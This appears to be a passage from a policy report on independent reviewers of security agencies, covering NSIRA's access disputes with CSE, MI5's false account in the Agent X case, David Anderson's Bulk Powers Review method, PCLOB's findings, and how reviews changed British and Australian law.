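A reviewer also needs a way to escalate when an agency refuses access. The IRTL can complain to Parliament or the press. NSIRA can go to the responsible minister, and it now publishes a judgment on each department's cooperation. A good statute would set out the steps for escalation and a deadline for each. Otherwise the reviewer must decide every time whether a late document justifies a public dispute.

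### Delay at Canada's signals intelligence agency

CSE's handling of requests from NSIRA shows how an agency can frustrate a reviewer without refusing anything. In 2021, when NSIRA requested material, CSE's staff searched for it and decided what was relevant before releasing any. NSIRA complained that this undercut its legal authority to decide relevance for itself and contributed to significant delays. The delays disrupted every review of CSE that year, and NSIRA did not accept that the pandemic could fully explain them. NSIRA had proposed several test cases in which its own staff would check CSE's records, but the two sides did not agree on any.

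CKPG Today's *‘Systemic difficulties’ hampered review of Canada’s cyberspy service* (2023) describes internal records in which NSIRA was blunter. A researcher, Bill Robinson, obtained them under Canada's access to information law. In them, NSIRA complained of a culture of "resisting and impeding" review and estimated that this added about three months to each review. A member of NSIRA had raised the problem with the defence minister in January 2021. CSE replied that it had complied with every request, and one of its deputy chiefs attributed the friction to "growing pains".

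Both accounts may be true, since an agency can comply with every request and still take far too long. In March 2023 CSE began a pilot project that gave NSIRA independent access to files related to its reviews. In a later review of how departments share security information, NSIRA found that CSE had met its expectations for responsiveness, but that long delays meant the immigration department had only partly met them. The pilot began more than two years after the complaint to the minister and several months after the critical annual report. Public criticism probably helped, though CSE had also reorganised the staff who deal with reviews.

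NSIRA also had trouble getting material from CSIS, despite having direct access there. In 2021 it asked for extra categories of material, including approved warrant applications and internal audits, for a yearly check on CSIS's activities. CSIS supplied only what the law required it to report. NSIRA knew about CSIS's breaches of the law in its operations only from what the agency's director had told the minister in an annual report.

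Some of the delay in reviews comes from the reviewers themselves. NSIRA's *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Secretariat 2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026) reports that staff took an average of 20 months to support a review in 2023–24 and 16 months in 2024–25. NSIRA aims for 12 months, but expects to lose about 12 full-time posts to budget cuts by 2028–29. An agency can more easily wait out a reviewer that is short of staff.

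### How MI5 misled its overseers

MI5 did much worse than delay in the case of Agent X. X was an MI5 informant. A former partner, known publicly as Beth, accused him of abusing her and of using his MI5 work to control her. MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny that anyone is its agent, but in June 2020 its head of communications told a BBC journalist, Daniel De Simone, that X was one.

In January 2022 the government went to court to stop the BBC from identifying X. A senior MI5 officer said in evidence that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied X's role to the BBC's journalist. *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025) describes how the special advocates in the case tried to check this by asking whether MI5 had ever made notes of its conversations with the journalist and what searches it had carried out. The government answered that there were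 no notes of "the June 2020 meeting", although there had been several conversations. MI5 had not searched for any notes, because the officer who had spoken to the BBC said that none existed. That officer later told an internal inquiry that he had "almost certainly" made notes. The government also said, wrongly, that MI5 had no policy of recording all calls with journalists.

Security-cleared lawyers asked these precise questions and explained why the answers mattered. The journalist could have corrected the record, but he did not know about the exchange because it was secret. MI5 treated the absence of a written record as evidence that nothing had happened, but the judges thought it should have made MI5 less sure.

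IPCO also examined the case because of the BBC. MI5 gives IPCO's inspectors a full list of its authorised agents, and they choose which cases to examine, but they had never chosen X's. IPCO (2025) says that MI5 wrote to it about the BBC's interest in January 2022, and that inspectors examined the case in detail that August. They found serious faults in MI5's record-keeping and in its care for the people affected by X's work. They also concluded from the files that MI5 had told the BBC about X. According to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, those files included an official record authorising a departure from the usual policy.

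IPCO sent MI5 a draft report in February 2023 so that MI5 could check the facts. MI5 strongly denied the finding that it had told the BBC. IPCO asked for documents written at the time to support the denial, first at a meeting in April and then in a letter from the Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, in December. MI5 had none, and instead gave "firm assurances" and copies of the evidence it had given the High Court. IPCO removed the finding, though it was correct, and sent MI5 the final report in March 2024.

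IPCO gave way to MI5 even though it had the legal right to see everything in the file and had read it correctly. The court evidence only repeated MI5's claim, though IPCO could reasonably assume that MI5 had taken care over what it told a court. Whether MI5 had told the BBC was also not central to the inspection, and IPCO kept and strengthened its criticism of the missing records.

The false account also misled the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In June 2024, in Beth's claim against MI5, the tribunal ruled that MI5 could continue to neither confirm nor deny that X was its agent. It wrote that MI5 had "gone to extensive lengths" to uphold that policy. Rupert Jones, now the IRTL, was one of the two members who heard the case.

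The truth came out in December 2024, when the BBC played MI5's lawyers a recording of one of the calls. MI5 apologised, and two inquiries, one internal and one by an outside lawyer, found that nobody had meant to mislead the court. In July 2025 Carr and colleagues held that both inquiries had serious procedural deficiencies and could not be relied on. They recommended a new investigation under the Commissioner. IPCO's *Agent X Investigation* records that the Prime Minister ordered it that September, using a power in the Investigatory Powers Act. IPCO then had to examine an episode in which it had withdrawn a correct finding. That was awkward, but few other bodies had the necessary clearances and legal powers.

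Sir John Goldring, Leveson's deputy, led the investigation. His team interviewed 36 people in five weeks and had a message sent to all current MI5 staff asking anyone with information to come forward. In IPCO's *Agent X Progress update to The Rt. Hon. Lord Hermer KC* (2025), Leveson called it "surprising" that relevant material was still turning up in December 2025, over three years after the first inspection.

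The findings came out in July 2026. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), the officer who had spoken to the journalist knew throughout what he had done and failed to report it, and others in MI5 also knew. He had also lacked proper authorisation. When MI5 reassured IPCO, it relied on the mistaken answers it had already given the court. Goldring also found that government lawyers had not explained the duty of candour to the officers whose information went into the witness statements.

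The Centre for Women's Justice's *IPCO report confirms 'serious failings' by MI5 to manage the risks* notes that by then MI5 had paid Beth a substantial settlement and its director general had apologised to her. He had also begun a programme of changes that IPCO will inspect. In 2025 the judges put off deciding whether to bring contempt proceedings against anyone, and legal proceedings were continuing when the report appeared.

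### Measuring access

Someone evaluating a reviewer's office can start by measuring how long agencies take to deliver the documents it requests. The reviewer should log the date of each request and the date of the last document that answers it, since an agency can send a few easy papers quickly and the rest months later. The slowest answers deserve as much attention as the average, because the most awkward documents may well be among them. IPCO first asked MI5 for written evidence in April 2023 and was still asking in December.

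An evaluator should also look at the share of requests that agencies refuse, the reason for each refusal, and the rank of the official who made it. The count should include partial refusals and requests the reviewer gave up on. A low refusal rate proves little by itself. CSE said it had complied with every request while NSIRA was complaining, and MI5 answered most of the special advocates' questions about Agent X, but some of its answers were false. The evaluator should therefore count replies of "We hold no such record" separately and note whether anyone searched.

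The most revealing test is probably whether the reviewer can search an agency's records without an escort. If so, the reviewer can take a sample of past requests, run the searches again and see what the agency left out. If not, the reviewer should at least get the list of search terms and repositories that NSIRA asks for, and be able to watch an official repeat a search. Searching would not have produced the notes of the calls to the BBC, which the officer no longer had, but IPCO's inspectors were able to work out what had happened by reading X's file themselves.

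## Testing what the agencies say

In the Agent X case, IPCO asked MI5 for documents, got assurances instead and accepted them. A reviewer who can see secret material still has to decide how far to believe what officials say about it. Officials who value a power can nearly always find an example of it working. The reviewer has to find out whether the example is accurate and typical, and whether the agency could have got the same result less intrusively.

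Outsiders rarely learn how a reviewer tested what the agencies said, but Anderson's Bulk Powers Review of 2016 describes his method in detail.

### The Bulk Powers Review

In spring 2016, Parliament was debating the bill that became the Investigatory Powers Act. The Labour opposition wanted an independent opinion on the bill's most controversial powers, and the government gave Anderson three months to provide one. His *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) explains that a bulk power gives the state large quantities of data, a significant part of which is unrelated to its current targets. Only MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which gathers intelligence from communications worldwide, could use the four powers he examined.

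With bulk interception, GCHQ taps some of the links that carry international internet traffic, filters the flow and keeps what may be useful. With bulk acquisition, MI5 and GCHQ get records from communications companies that show who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said. The government first admitted using this power in November 2015. Bulk personal datasets are large databases about a wide range of people, many of whom are of no interest to the agencies. Bulk equipment interference, which GCHQ had never carried out, means hacking devices abroad before the agency knows enough about them to tell a minister how intrusive the operation will be.

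The deadline left no time for vetting, so Anderson chose three advisers who already had clearance. Bob Nowill had been GCHQ's director of technology and engineering before 2005. Gordon Meldrum had been director of intelligence at the National Crime Agency, which uses the three agencies' intelligence against organised crime. Cathryn McGahey, a barrister, had challenged secret evidence as a special advocate.

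### Putting the agencies to proof

Anderson required the agencies to give "strict proof" that their powers were useful, although several earlier reviewers with clearance had said they were. He took this rule from human rights law, under which a state must justify interfering with people's privacy, even if it only stores data that nobody reads. An agency that could not show a single successful use of an existing power would fail this test.

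The rule also applied to Anderson's own earlier opinion. In 2015 he wrote that he had "not the slightest doubt" about the value of bulk interception. When he began the new review, he said publicly that he was "not too proud to change my mind".

Anderson then needed a definition of success. Arrests and foiled plots are easy to count, but much intelligence work is useful long before either happens. The government's published case for the powers used overlapping categories, so he asked the agencies to agree on clearer ones. They proposed three stages: identifying a person or threat, understanding it, and acting on it. He asked whether a bulk power had made a "significant contribution" at one of these stages, rather than whether it had produced a result alone, because most results come from several sources of intelligence.

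The agencies presented about 60 case studies, and the team questioned some 85 officials. The team read intelligence reports written at the time of the operations and asked the analysts involved why they had made particular decisions. It also watched analysts work on current operations at MI5 and GCHQ. By early July the agencies had spent more than 2,200 hours of staff time on the review, with a month still to go.

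In one case, GCHQ used data from bulk interception to find hostages in Afghanistan within 72 hours of their kidnapping. It then learned from intercepted messages that their lives were in immediate danger, and a military team rescued them. Anderson's team asked why GCHQ had not applied for an ordinary targeted warrant once it knew which phone or email address to watch. GCHQ replied that targeted interception was not feasible there. Anderson concluded that without the bulk power, at least one hostage would very probably have died before a rescue.

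Questions like this are counterfactual tests of what would have happened if the agency had not had the power. The agencies sometimes made concessions. MI6 did not claim that it needed bulk personal datasets to do its work, only that without them it would be slower, take more risks and miss opportunities. GCHQ accepted that it could have got some of its evidence in a child abuse case by asking communications companies. MI5, however, said it was "difficult if not impossible" to work out how much extra time and money the alternatives would have taken, and Anderson reached no firm conclusion on that. He compared bulk powers only with other methods of investigation. He thought it was a political question whether the government would do more good by spending the same money on armed police, and he had no evidence on it.

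Anderson did not think a few success stories, however well documented, could establish a power's overall value, so he asked how often the agencies used each power and what had gone wrong. MI5 had reported 230 errors in 18 months in its access to bulk communications data. Some of GCHQ's targeted hacking had made people's computers fail. Information like this is better evidence of how careful an agency is than of whether a power works.

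The agencies' internal papers were more revealing. Anderson asked for all those about the usefulness of the powers, including any that hurt the agencies' case. The request was apparently unprecedented, but the agencies handed over a large quantity of unredacted material, including a document in which GCHQ admitted "shortcomings" in one area of its hacking. Anderson also noted when a paper had an obvious purpose, such as an enthusiastic account of bulk interception from November 2015, when GCHQ was bidding for money. He judged from the papers as a whole that encryption was probably making bulk interception gradually less valuable outside cyber-defence.

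He found a proven operational case for the three powers already in use.

| Power | Cases the agencies presented | Scale of use | Operational case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | 13 from GCHQ | Source for just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reporting | Proven |
| Bulk acquisition | 25 from MI5 | Source for about 5% of GCHQ's intelligence reporting; 20,042 applications by MI5 in 2015 | Proven |
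| Bulk personal datasets | 24 from MI6 and 10 from MI5 | Open to all MI5 investigators and about 80% of MI6's operational staff | Proven |
| Bulk equipment interference | Two real operations under a narrower hacking power, plus hypothetical examples | Never used | Distinct, but not yet proven |

Anderson's only recommendation was to create a panel of technical advisers. He did not decide whether the powers were proportionate, meaning whether their benefits justified intruding on so many people's privacy. The government had excluded that question, and Anderson later wrote that he would have resisted if ministers had asked him to answer it. He believed his office would best protect its reputation by drawing only conclusions that followed from evidence, and that Parliament should make the broader value judgement.

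This was a sensible limit for a reviewer with no democratic mandate. But most members of Parliament could not see the secret cases, so they had to weigh the intrusion against benefits they knew only in summary. They might also have taken "proven operational case" as general approval. Anderson tried to prevent that misreading by writing that it would be wrong to pass every useful power into law, since "that way lies a police state".

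### Weaknesses in the method

The agencies chose the cases, and presumably chose favourable ones. MI5's 25 examples of bulk acquisition show that the power sometimes works, but not how often a search leads nowhere. A random sample of 25 from the 20,042 applications MI5 made in 2015 would have given a rough idea of that rate.

The agencies' records could not fill this gap, because the agencies made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception failed and did not count failed searches of bulk personal datasets. Managers said that an analyst whose first search found nothing would keep trying until one succeeded. Anderson had the impression that the agencies considered bulk interception so obviously valuable that they saw no need to measure its value. A stricter reviewer might have counted the missing figures against the agencies, since they had the burden of proof.

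The team also checked some cases less thoroughly than others. For nine of the 13 interception cases, it saw documents from the time and questioned people who knew the operations. It could do neither for the other four, which GCHQ supplied later. Anderson already knew about two of these four from earlier work. The other two were the only interception cases about organised crime, so his conclusion that the power was vital in that field must depend on other evidence, such as intelligence reports and internal papers. Readers can work this out because Anderson disclosed which cases he had not been able to check.

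The campaign group Liberty (2016) argued that Anderson had answered the wrong question, because surveillance must be necessary, not just useful, to be lawful. On 6 June 2016 the security minister, John Hayes, had assured Labour's Keir Starmer in writing that the review would decide whether the bulk powers were "necessary". The terms of reference, published the next day, did not include the word in their description of what Anderson had to examine. Anderson explained in a footnote that he had avoided calling the powers necessary because people might think he was judging whether they were proportionate or desirable.

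Liberty was largely right about this, although Anderson did more than ask whether the powers were useful. He examined necessity in one ordinary sense by testing alternatives, and concluded that in the great majority of cases other methods could not have matched what the bulk powers contributed. But many of the alternatives he rejected would have worked more slowly, or at greater cost or risk. Liberty cited a 2016 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights required secret surveillance to be strictly necessary for obtaining vital intelligence in an individual operation. MI6's concession suggests that some uses of personal datasets might not pass that test.

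Liberty also complained that the agencies had defined success themselves. Under the agencies' three stages, a power counts as successful if it helps to identify someone, even if that leads to no further result. Anderson had good reasons to count early contributions, but he could have written the categories himself or asked somebody with no interest in the result to write them.

Critics also complained that two of the three advisers came from agencies that either used the powers or relied on their results. Anderson replied that he needed Nowill's rare knowledge of GCHQ's secret systems to challenge GCHQ on technical matters. He also had McGahey to cross-examine officials, and he put to the agencies many of the points that campaigners and outside experts had raised. Liberty would have preferred to pause the bill and allow six to twelve months, enough time for independent experts to get security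 clearance. That seems the better answer, since the shortage of independent advisers resulted mostly from the deadline.

Liberty had also sent Anderson a detailed proposal for filtering traffic before GCHQ stored it, and complained that he had ignored this alternative. The complaint is a little unfair. In one of its two main methods, GCHQ already compared traffic with a list of known phone numbers and email addresses almost instantly and discarded everything that did not match. Anderson said in a footnote that it was unclear whether Liberty objected to this. GCHQ's other method kept more data for complicated searches, which Anderson said could not yet be done that quickly. He still should have answered such a detailed proposal directly in the main text, particularly as it came from the powers' leading critics.

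The fourth power, bulk equipment interference, raises a problem with the burden of proof. If the agencies had to prove their case strictly, "not yet proven" should mean that they had failed. Anderson instead accepted their case in principle and urged "very considerable caution", and the bill went ahead with the power in it. A reviewer can reasonably say that an untested power might prove useful, but a law based on such a forecast should probably require a fresh review after the power's first uses.

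No outsider could repeat Anderson's work. He agreed with Liberty that the government's published examples contained too little detail to analyse, and he could print only short summaries of the cases he saw. In *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), the statement he issued with the report as Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, Anderson said the report was published unaltered, with no redactions and no confidential annex. Officials had checked the draft for errors and secrets and called for some minor changes, but Anderson said nobody had pressed him to alter his views. Leaving out an annex assured readers that there was no secret set of conclusions. But a classified record of each case would have let Parliament's intelligence committee, or a later reviewer, check the reasoning.

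Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, called David Anderson's report "the most detailed examination of the bulk powers" in *David Anderson publishes his Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016). The report is strong evidence that the three existing powers had sometimes been decisive, but weak evidence of how often.

### Checking an agency's own inquiry

Anderson used a different method after terrorists attacked Westminster, Manchester, London Bridge and Finsbury Park in the spring and summer of 2017. MI5 and counter-terrorism police reviewed how they had handled intelligence about the attackers. Anderson, who had left office as reviewer four months earlier, agreed to assess the quality of these reviews. The agencies wrote nine highly classified reviews, which ran to 1,150 pages and made 126 recommendations.

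Anderson did not run the reviews, but he spent long periods inside the headquarters of MI5 and the Metropolitan Police, attending meetings and asking for documents. He commented on drafts many hundreds of times, by his estimate, often to demand proof or to challenge a claim that an error had not mattered. By his account, the agencies acted on every comment, wholly or in substantial part.

This method avoided the main weakness of the Bulk Powers Review. The attacks determined which cases were examined, so MI5 could not offer more flattering examples instead, and the authorities had not prevented any of the four. But the review teams still decided what to investigate first and how to tell the story. Outsiders cannot compare the teams' early drafts with the final versions, and almost all the evidence that Anderson improved the reviews comes from Anderson himself.

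Anderson recommended the arrangement with reservations. An institution ordered to examine itself may do so superficially or prepare its defence, and its staff can dismiss an outsider with no authority over the inquiry as an irritant. He was also "acutely conscious" that he could damage his reputation by associating himself with a process others managed. If the reviews had been evasive, MI5 and the police could still have cited his involvement.

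Anderson believed the arrangement had worked this time because the attacks had shocked MI5 and the police into considering radical change. They were also more committed to carrying out recommendations they had written themselves. The Home Secretary later asked him to report on whether they had done so, which gave him a second chance to find out if the two organisations had been sincere in their reviews. A reviewer should probably insist on a follow-up like this before agreeing to take part.

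### Two verdicts from one American board

PCLOB examined two surveillance programmes in 2014 and reached very different conclusions about their value. It published the first report on 23 January, its chairman told Congress (*Statement of David Medine*, Medine, 2014). The report covered telephone records that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, collected under section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act.

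The NSA collected nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. If analysts had reasonable grounds to link a number to terrorism, they could look up its contacts and then the contacts of those contacts. In 2012 they started these searches from only about 300 numbers.

After receiving classified briefings and studying classified documents, the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Anderson records that the board found only one case in seven years in which the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect, and that person had not been involved in planning an attack. The programme had produced some extra leads about known suspects'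 contacts, but these largely duplicated what the FBI was already finding by its own methods.

The second report, in July 2014, was about section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government make communications companies help it collect the calls and emails of particular foreigners abroad. The board found that the programme had uncovered previously unknown terrorist plots and enabled the authorities to disrupt them. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information from the programme, and the share had risen every year. The board concluded that the government could have monitored far fewer people if it had needed a court's approval for each target.

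Privacy campaigners used the first report as evidence against bulk powers in general, and criticised the second. But readers who cannot see the evidence have more reason to trust a favourable verdict if the same reviewer has recently given an unfavourable one. Anderson had also told the government in 2015 that it had not made a good enough case for forcing companies to keep records of people's internet connections.

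The board seems to have set a harder test than Anderson did. It looked for a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation, while he looked for a significant contribution at any stage. The American telephone programme might have passed the first part of his test, because it provided leads and helped to rule out links between foreign plots and the United States. But it would probably have failed his counterfactual test, because the FBI was getting much of the same information without it.

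Anderson denied that the board's verdict on telephone records applied to bulk acquisition in Britain. The British power could cover emails and location data as well as calls, and analysts could use it for many more purposes. MI5 also made 20,042 applications in 2015, which suggests a very different programme from one with about 300 starting numbers. These are good reasons not to assume that the British power was equally useless. But heavy use does not show that a power works, as Anderson acknowledged elsewhere in his report.

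The board also went further than Anderson on law and values. It found that section 215 did not give the telephone programme an adequate legal basis, and it questioned whether Americans should accept the routine collection of all their call records for such small benefits. That question was easier to answer once the board had found that the programme achieved very little. It is harder to judge whether great benefits justify the intrusion, and Anderson left that judgement to Parliament.

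### A checklist for testing secret claims

- Publish the exact question before starting. "Is it useful?", "Could another method do it?" and "Is it worth the intrusion?" need different evidence.
- Write the definition of success without the agency's help, and decide in advance what result would count as failure.
- Take a random sample from the agency's records of use. Add cases that events have chosen, such as attacks that the agency did not prevent.
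- Ask for documents from the time in every case, and tell readers which cases rest only on the agency's word.
- Ask people who did not use the power what they already knew or could have found out by other means.
- Get internal papers about failures as well as successes, and give less weight to any that an official wrote to win money or a warrant.
- If the agency keeps no record of failures, count this against its claim.
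- Include at least one person who understands the technology and one who has never worked for the agencies or relied on their intelligence.
- Leave a classified record that a successor could use to repeat the work.
- Before joining an inquiry that the agency runs, get written permission to publish disagreements and to return later to check what has changed.

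## Turning findings into changes in the law

An independent reviewer can read the secret files, test what the agencies say about them and publish a convincing report, but can only recommend changes, and ministers can still do nothing. Some reports have reshaped British surveillance and terrorism law, while others by the same reviewer changed almost nothing. A report's effect often depended less on its quality than on who had asked for it and when it arrived.

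### Routes to influence

Ministers are most likely to accept a recommendation directly when they asked for the report themselves, as Anderson noticed during his second term as reviewer. They commissioned five one-off reports from him, each as a way out of a political conflict, so they needed an answer they could use. His annual reports dealt with problems he had picked himself, which the Home Office might not have considered problems. Officials accepted some of those recommendations straight away, but took up others only after lawyers or journalists had argued for them and a court or parliamentary committee had supported them.

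The power to stop and question travellers at ports changed indirectly. In 2011 Anderson listed 14 elements of the power that he thought the government should consult on and review. By 2016, 13 of them had changed through legislation, court rulings and other routes. But he had asked for consultation and review, not for those particular changes. The figure suggests that he was good at spotting weak points in the power, but it doesn't show how many of them would have remained without him.

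Courts can force a change in the law. The European Court of Human Rights drew on Lord Carlile's reports when it ruled against Britain over stop and search without suspicion, and the government then repealed and replaced the power in 2011.

Parliamentary committees can invite reviewers to give evidence on subjects outside their formal remit. Anderson had no responsibility for Prevent, the government's programme to stop people from being drawn into terrorism, but two committees invited him to give evidence on it. He repeatedly called for more openness about the programme, and thought the Home Office had begun to listen when it published figures on the people referred to Prevent.

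A reviewer probably has the most influence when the government needs an arbiter. If two coalition parties disagree and neither can make the other give way, both may find an outsider's answer easier to accept than each other's. Ministers used Anderson this way in September 2014, when they asked him for the secret report he wrote in six days.

### Arbitrating on relocation

The dispute was about moving terrorism suspects away from home. Under control orders, the government had sent 23 unconvicted suspects to live in towns up to two or three hours' travel away. Liberty called this "internal exile". The courts mostly upheld the relocations, and none of the 23 absconded while living away from home.

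In 2011 Parliament replaced control orders with a milder system, Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (TPIMs), which did not allow relocation. Two men then absconded, one in 2012 and one in 2013. The Labour opposition attacked the government over the escapes, and ministers became reluctant to impose TPIMs on anyone new.

The Prime Minister, his Liberal Democrat deputy and the Home Secretary could not agree on what to do, and they asked Anderson whether banning suspects from particular areas would be enough. He concluded that it would not, because a suspect could still meet dangerous associates in his own neighbourhood. He recommended bringing back relocation, with limits written into the statute.

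Anderson made ten recommendations in all, and thought some of the others would be easier for the Liberal Democrats to accept. He proposed a narrower definition of the activity that could lead to a TPIM, and negotiated its wording with the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. He also wanted involvement in terrorism to be established on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

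The government seemed keen to say that it had accepted all ten recommendations, but Anderson says it carried out one or two only in part. For example, Parliament adopted the balance of probabilities test but did not extend it to the courts as he had suggested. Even so, his recommendations formed the basis of the revised TPIMs in use since 2015, a faster change in the law than most reviewers can expect from a secret report.

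### A Question of Trust

Anderson's most influential report, *A Question of Trust*, also began with a political bargain. In April 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down the directive under which British phone and internet companies had to keep records of their customers' communications. The police relied heavily on these records, so the government rushed an emergency law through Parliament in a few days.

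To pass the emergency law, the government needed help from the Liberal Democrats and Labour, who got two concessions. The law would expire at the end of 2016, and Anderson would first advise on what should replace it. The government therefore had a deadline for passing a new law and would have his report when it started drafting.

Home Office officials advised Anderson to interpret his task narrowly, because Parliament was unlikely to have time for a large bill. He ignored the advice. His terms of reference covered the whole law on investigatory powers, which he described as "incomprehensible to all but a tiny band of initiates", and he recommended replacing it with a new one written from scratch.

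The report, delivered in May 2015, made 125 recommendations, one of them in a private letter to the Prime Minister. Anderson wanted much more openness about surveillance, judges to approve warrants, and a powerful new oversight body. He did not recommend adding new powers or withdrawing any that the authorities were already using. According to Anderson, the "overwhelming majority" of the recommendations took effect in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and IPCO is one result.

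Ministers departed from the report in some important ways. They agreed that a senior judge should approve warrants before they took effect, but insisted that a minister authorise them too. The Royal United Services Institute's panel had proposed this "double lock". Ministers also took a new power to make companies keep records of people's internet connections. Anderson had found the evidence for this power inadequate, and the government made a better case to parliamentary committees before it legislated. Anderson also doubted whether the Act's rules on access to communications data collected in bulk were strict enough.

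Anderson's influence on the dispute over internet connections is hard to measure, and counting accepted recommendations would understate it. The government overrode him, but it also had to justify the power more thoroughly because he had found the original case too weak.

Anderson does not claim all the credit for the Act. The European court's ruling and the expiry date had made some new law necessary. Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had revealed extensive British surveillance in 2013, and Parliament's intelligence committee was also calling for reform. The intelligence agencies, judges and members of Parliament then received the report favourably, as did The Guardian, which had published many of Snowden's revelations.

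Approval of these warrants by judges is the best evidence of Anderson's own influence. Ministers had previously controlled the warrants alone, and he thought the proposal could easily have made his whole report unacceptable to them. The emergency law would probably have been replaced whatever he wrote, but it did not require ministers to share this power.

### Reviews that came too late or too early

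Two of Anderson's other one-off reviews had little effect. One examined deportation with assurances, under which Britain deports a terrorism suspect after the receiving country promises not to mistreat them. The government had raised the idea of regular reviews in January 2011, when it hoped to use the policy more widely. It did not commission one until November 2013, after it had finally sent the preacher Abu Qatada to Jordan for trial.

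The government did not consult Anderson on the terms of reference. The legal campaign group JUSTICE complained that the terms were designed only to make the policy easier to administer, which Anderson considered "only a little unfair". His surveillance reviews then delayed the work. By the time he finished in February 2017, deportations under the policy had stopped. The European Court of Human Rights had imposed strict conditions, and human rights had deteriorated in several of the countries concerned. Anderson had no procedural short cuts to offer the government. He thought the most lasting part of the report was probably a study of international law by his adviser, Clive Walker.

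The review of citizenship removal came too early. In 2014 Parliament revived a power to take British citizenship from some naturalised people even if this left them stateless, and required a review of the power's first year. Nobody used the power in that year, so Anderson had no cases to examine, and his 17-page report was limited to likely legal and practical problems.

Both failures were largely avoidable. A law that creates a new power could require a review after a set number of uses, or after a set time if the power is rarely used. A reviewer should also see the draft terms of reference before accepting a commission, and should be able to refuse it if the terms exclude the most important question. Even a prompt deportation review would have been largely unable to assess the wider merits of the policy.

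### Australia's postponed safeguards

A government can welcome a report and leave its central proposals undecided, as Australia's recently did. Jake Blight, who was the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) until November 2026, reviewed three hacking powers that Parliament had created in 2021. With a warrant, the police can interfere with data to disrupt a crime, take over someone's online account or gather intelligence on a criminal network. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, which collects intelligence on organised crime, had the same powers.

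Blight thought the powers were effective but found the warrant system "not fit for purpose", according to INSLM's *Cyber-power safeguards not fit for purpose*. The system derived from one designed more than a century ago for physical searches. Members of an administrative tribunal had issued all the warrants he examined. He wanted retired judges to issue warrants instead, with access to independent technical advice and with public interest monitors commenting on applications.

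Blight made 21 recommendations in July 2025. The Australian Government (2025) agreed to four, partly agreed to two and "noted" the other 15. Three of the four it accepted let the agencies keep most of the powers, and the fourth extended one kind of warrant to six months. Blight had made all four conditional on his proposals for a better warrant system, but the government only noted those proposals and promised to consider them later.

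The government's reason was that any new safeguards should apply to all electronic surveillance. It argued that running a separate body for the few hacking warrants issued each year would be impractical, a difficulty Blight had acknowledged. The argument is reasonable, but the wider reform began in 2020 and should have taken two years.

The government was less convincing about candour. Blight wanted the law to require officers to tell whoever issues a warrant about any facts that count against it. The government replied that he had found no evidence of officers failing to do so. But a reviewer may find no evidence because officers have withheld it, as MI5's overseers discovered in the Agent X case.

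Blight recommended that prosecutors be allowed to disclose material from network warrants if it might help to clear a defendant. An amendment allowing this soon followed, taking effect on 5 November 2025. The government also agreed that people ordered to assist with a warrant should be free to get legal advice, but it believed the law already allowed this and promised only to consider whether to make it clearer.

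Australia's hacking powers were due to expire in September 2026. The opposition politician Julian Leeser, in *Parliament Speeches*, supported a bill to extend them by three years but criticised the government for slow progress on the wider reform. Both main parties wanted the powers to continue, so the approaching expiry date put little pressure on ministers to accept the safeguards. In 2014, by contrast, the British opposition could bargain because the government needed its help to pass the emergency law within days.

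The reply on the hacking powers took about seven months. An earlier INSLM, Grant Donaldson, waited more than three years for a reply on post-sentence orders, which let courts detain or supervise people convicted of terrorism after they have served their sentences. Parliament received his report on 30 March 2023 (INSLM, *Post sentence orders*, 2023). The government responded on the day it introduced a new counter-terrorism bill (Rowland and Burke, *Bolstering Australia's Counter-Terrorism Laws*, 2026), which the Australian Government Solicitor (2026) dates to 12 August 2026.

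Courts continued to use the scheme in the meantime. In *That funny feeling in Division 105A of the Criminal Code*, Naylor (2024) describes the case of Abdul Nacer Benbrika, whom a court released on a supervision order in December 2023 after almost 20 years in custody. Donaldson's findings had reached Parliament within a month because of Australia's deadline for publishing reports, but that deadline did not speed up the government's response.

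Blight had more success with secrecy offences. He argued that a government classification stamp should not determine whether someone has committed a crime, because tens of thousands of officials can apply one without recording their reasons. The Strategist's *Think you know terrorism when you see it?* (2025) described his secrecy recommendations as agreed but not yet acted on. In August 2026 he told LSJ Online, a legal magazine, that the government had accepted his argument and that a bill was before Parliament.

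Parliament has also given the INSLM more freedom to choose subjects. Previously, the office could review only a fixed list of terrorism-related laws on its own initiative. An independent review of the intelligence agencies, published in March 2025, recommended extending this power to any federal law on counter-terrorism or national security, according to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security. The Parliament of Australia's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill 2025* (2025) records that the change became law in December 2025.

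Anderson had asked for a similar extension in Britain, using wording inspired by Australia's Act. The British government gave him several more statutes to review but refused the broader power, warning of uncertainty and "an unhelpful precedent". A wide remit matters most when ministers would rather not commission a review, but in those cases they may also be slower to act on the findings.

### Measuring influence

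The easiest measure of a reviewer's influence is the share of recommendations that the government accepts. It is also easy to misread.

| Review | What the reviewer put forward | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Port powers (UK, 2011) | 14 elements to consult on and review | 13 had changed by 2016 |
| Relocation (UK, 2014) | 10 recommendations | Government said it accepted all; one or two only in part |
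| *A Question of Trust* (UK, 2015) | 125 recommendations | Large majority reflected in the 2016 Act |
| Bulk powers (UK, 2016) | 1 recommendation | Enacted in 2016 |
| Police hacking (Australia, 2025) | 21 recommendations | 4 agreed, 2 agreed in part, 15 noted |

The Bulk Powers Review did best by this measure, with a perfect score, because Anderson recommended only a panel of technical advisers. A reviewer could get a similar score every year by asking for clearer guidance and better statistics. Those may be worth having, but a reviewer who cares about the score will be tempted to leave out anything ministers might refuse.

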